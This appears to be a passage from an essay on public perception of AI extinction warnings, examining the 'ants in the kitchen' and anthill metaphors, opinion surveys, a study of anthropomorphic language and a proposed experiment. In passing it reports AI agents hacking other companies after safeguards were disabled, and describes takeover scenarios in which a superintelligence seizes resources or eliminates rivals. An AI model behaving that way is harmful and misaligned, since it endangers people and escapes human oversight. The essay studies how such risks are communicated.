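Several writers who doubted that machines would be malicious saw malice, or at least fault, in people. Solnit's essay *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) is subtitled "The Worshippers of Machines Versus Human Beings", so "they" are apparently the machines' admirers. Cook ended his title by blaming "dumb billionaires". Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to kill one another than of AI killing everyone.

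Hiltzik made the fullest case, arguing that the AI systems which had recently hacked other companies were still under human control, and that their handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. He pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face. He also quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objected to stories about rogue agents that escape from cages and scheme together. She blamed the people who had failed to make the tests safe.

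Mitchell's complaint resembles Yudkowsky's earlier objection to imagining AI as human, but she drew a different conclusion. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without human feelings could still be dangerous because of its goal, while Mitchell and Hiltzik held engineers and managers responsible rather than the machine.

They may well be right about who was responsible, but the disabled safeguard explains only how the agents were able to break in, not why they did. If a zookeeper leaves a cage unlocked, the escape is the zookeeper's fault, but visitors still need to know whether the animal is dangerous. Hiltzik's readers learned to distrust the Terminator picture without learning that a machine could be dangerous for some other reason.

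### The ants in the kitchen

One listener did put the idea into her own words on television. According to Rise for Animals, Soares described in the interview an AI that would accumulate power, use up critical resources and leave the world uninhabitable for people, with the excuse "Sorry, it's nothing personal." In this version people die because the AI takes what they need, much as in the 2010 paper from his institute.

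One of the anchors interviewing him compared this to the ants in her kitchen, which she poisons without hating them.

The anchor had plainly understood that killing doesn't require malice, but she had replaced indifference with hostility that serves a goal. Soares's AI makes the world unlivable while doing something else, whereas she kills ants on purpose and also puts down the poison "so that future ants don't colonize".

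The mistake was understandable. Soares himself has argued that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building a rival, and the anchor's example of poisoning ants in the kitchen illustrates this fairly well. But a viewer who remembered only that example would expect an AI to seek people out, which Hawking's example of the dam doesn't suggest.

Her remark doesn't reveal whether she was any more worried after the interview than before it. That would take a survey.

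### What do people picture?

The best-known early survey is "Scary Robots", which Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019. They asked a nationally representative sample of people in the United Kingdom what AI was and how they felt about eight common stories of its future, four hopeful and four fearful. About 42 per cent gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots.

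Of the eight stories, those about automation were the most familiar, followed by those about AI becoming more powerful than people. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or extends it, produced more excitement than concern. Many British people therefore already knew and feared the idea of a takeover, but the survey did not separate those who imagined a hateful machine from those who imagined an indifferent one.

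*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months, on the reasoning that a metaphor can reveal attitudes to a new technology that people often struggle to describe directly. The study grouped the answers into 20 dominant metaphors, then used language models to score how human, warm and competent each answer made AI seem.

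Americans generally pictured AI as warm and competent. Over the year, scores for warmth rose by 41 per cent and for human likeness by 34 per cent. Warmth here means roughly that AI seems friendly and well-meaning, which is the opposite of malice but also quite different from indifference. If these Americans needed correcting, it was on Yudkowsky's second point, that the AI doesn't love you either.

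But the participants were describing AI in general, and most of them were probably thinking of the chatbots they used. Someone could think of ChatGPT as a friendly assistant and still imagine a future superintelligence as Skynet.

### Do people worry more?

Polls on whether people worry about AI are easier to find. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated 9 September 2026 with about 2,300 responses, in which 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Joe Weisenthal described the results as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. Franzen warns that the firm is aligned with the Democrats, and that a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions in earlier AI polls.

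If opinion did move that quickly, the ant comparison can't have contributed much. It had been in print for more than a decade, and the news that week was mostly about Coxon, Hubinger and their numbers. Ball describes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of opinion, taken before and after an evening event at Harvard that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and put the opposing arguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the analysis covers the 89 who answered both before and after the event.

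They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or disempower humanity as severely and permanently, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by only one range, from a midpoint of 50 per cent to a midpoint of 70. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. 54 people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

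| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The 20 per cent of experts who became less worried were only two people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median answer before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares, one of whom gave the talk they were evaluating, acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, though the survey was anonymous.

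The evening shows that an hour of argument can make some people more worried. But the survey had no question about why an AI might kill anyone. A newcomer who raised their estimate might have understood that an AI could kill without hating, or might simply have found Soares convincing.

National polls also don't show whether people expect AI to destroy humanity out of hostility, like Skynet, or incidentally, as a dam might flood an anthill. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Few chose AI, and far more chose nuclear war. In a poll that July for the AI Policy Institute, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

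### Does human-sounding language mislead people?

Critics often complain that writers mislead the public by describing AI as if it were a person. If they are right, removing that language should change what people believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans.

Most participants read 7 or 8 pages of neutral articles, either about language models like ChatGPT or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these participants read a version with human-sounding language and half a version without it. For example, they read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Everyone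 answered questions before and after reading, including some about responsibility for harm and losing control of AI.

The human-sounding language made little or no difference. When the researchers analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was unclear on the other.

The Doomsday articles changed some opinions. Readers became more negative about AI's overall effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the results were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control was inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophe.

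People who had read the Doomsday articles also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, which statisticians normally consider weak. If the effect is real, warnings about AI could encourage the habit of thinking of it as human, which Yudkowsky was trying to break.

This experiment comes closest to testing the ant images, but it is only loosely relevant. Saying that a machine "thinks" is quite different from saying that it hates people, and none of the versions compared a malicious AI with an indifferent one. The results give some reason to doubt that small changes of wording matter much after one reading. Readers may remember only that AI would kill people, even if a writer carefully replaces "wants to kill us" with "would kill us as a side effect".

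### Why harm without intent may alarm people less

In July 2006, while Yudkowsky's draft was circulating, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert explained in the Los Angeles Times why people worried so little about climate change. He argued that the human brain responds most strongly to threats that are deliberate, morally offensive, close at hand and sudden, and that climate change was none of these. He thought fighting climate change would have been a national priority if a brutal dictator were causing it.

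Skynet has all four features. The ant images remove the first and probably weaken the second, since people aren't outraged by a dam. A warning that begins "it won't hate you" may therefore be more accurate than the Terminator picture but less alarming.

Gilbert's explanation also fits the autumn of 2026 rather well. Coxon gave the machine no motive, but he accused two companies of gambling with people's lives, which is a moral offence with human culprits. He also put the danger close at hand, saying it could all be over by the end of the decade. This may partly explain why his post spread so widely and why so many columnists preferred to write about billionaires. It is only a guess, because his warning differed from earlier ones in many other ways.

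Experiments support part of Gilbert's case. In a 2013 paper, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had people read about identical harms that someone had caused either on purpose or by mistake. In one story, the head of a company makes an investment that costs his employees money. People judged the harm to be greater when he had meant to harm them. The difference appeared when people estimated a sum of money, and it remained when Ames and Fiske paid them for accuracy. By the same reasoning, people might think of extinction as slightly less terrible if the machine that caused it had nothing against them.

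But people sometimes blame those who cause harm through indifference. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

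The chairman gives the environment a *w* of zero, like the AI in Yudkowsky's line, and the damage is a side effect. Yet 82 per cent of people who heard this story said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed the story so that the programme would help the environment, but the chairman still didn't care, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

Listeners may therefore hear "it would destroy us without caring" as describing something done on purpose. That would make indifference more alarming than Gilbert's argument suggests, and might explain why the anchor moved so easily from a side effect to poison. However, people expect a chairman to care about the environment and blame him when he doesn't. They may not expect the same of a machine, and so might treat an indifferent AI more like bad weather.

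### How could someone test the anthill?

No published experiment seems to have tested the ant images themselves. An experiment would need to separate the ants from the denial of malice, because Hawking's answer contains both. It could do this with four short warnings, one with the ants, one with the denial, one with both and one with neither, all with the same length, speaker and stated probability of disaster.

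| | The warning denies hatred | The warning doesn't mention hatred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ants | It wouldn't hate us, but builders don't hate ants either, and they flood anthills. | It could destroy us as builders destroy an anthill. |
| No ants | It wouldn't hate us, but it could destroy us in the course of another project. | It could destroy us. |

For comparison, a fifth group could read the Terminator version, in which a machine hates people. The researchers would assign people to the groups at random and measure repetition, understanding and worry separately.

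Researchers could measure repetition by asking people a week later to explain the warning to a friend and counting how many mention ants. They could measure worry by reusing the Harvard survey's questions about probability and global priority.

Understanding is harder to measure, because someone who has just read "it wouldn't hate us" can repeat the words without grasping them. A better question comes from the case of the ants that move away before the builders arrive. Suppose everyone could move to a place the AI would never have any use for and from which they could never interfere with it. Would the AI go after them? Readers should answer no if they have understood the anthill comparison and yes if they still picture malice.

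A second question could be the same except that people in the new place could still switch the AI off. The AI would then have a reason to go after them, even though it bears them no ill will. Readers who again answered no would have concluded from the anthill comparison that a dangerous AI simply ignores people, the misunderstanding that critics of the comparison should worry about most.

The experiment would need more people than the 97 who read the Doomsday articles. Suppose 50 per cent of the readers of one warning and 60 per cent of the readers of another answered the first question correctly. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or just under 2,000 for all five. If the true difference were 5 percentage points, they would need about four times as many.
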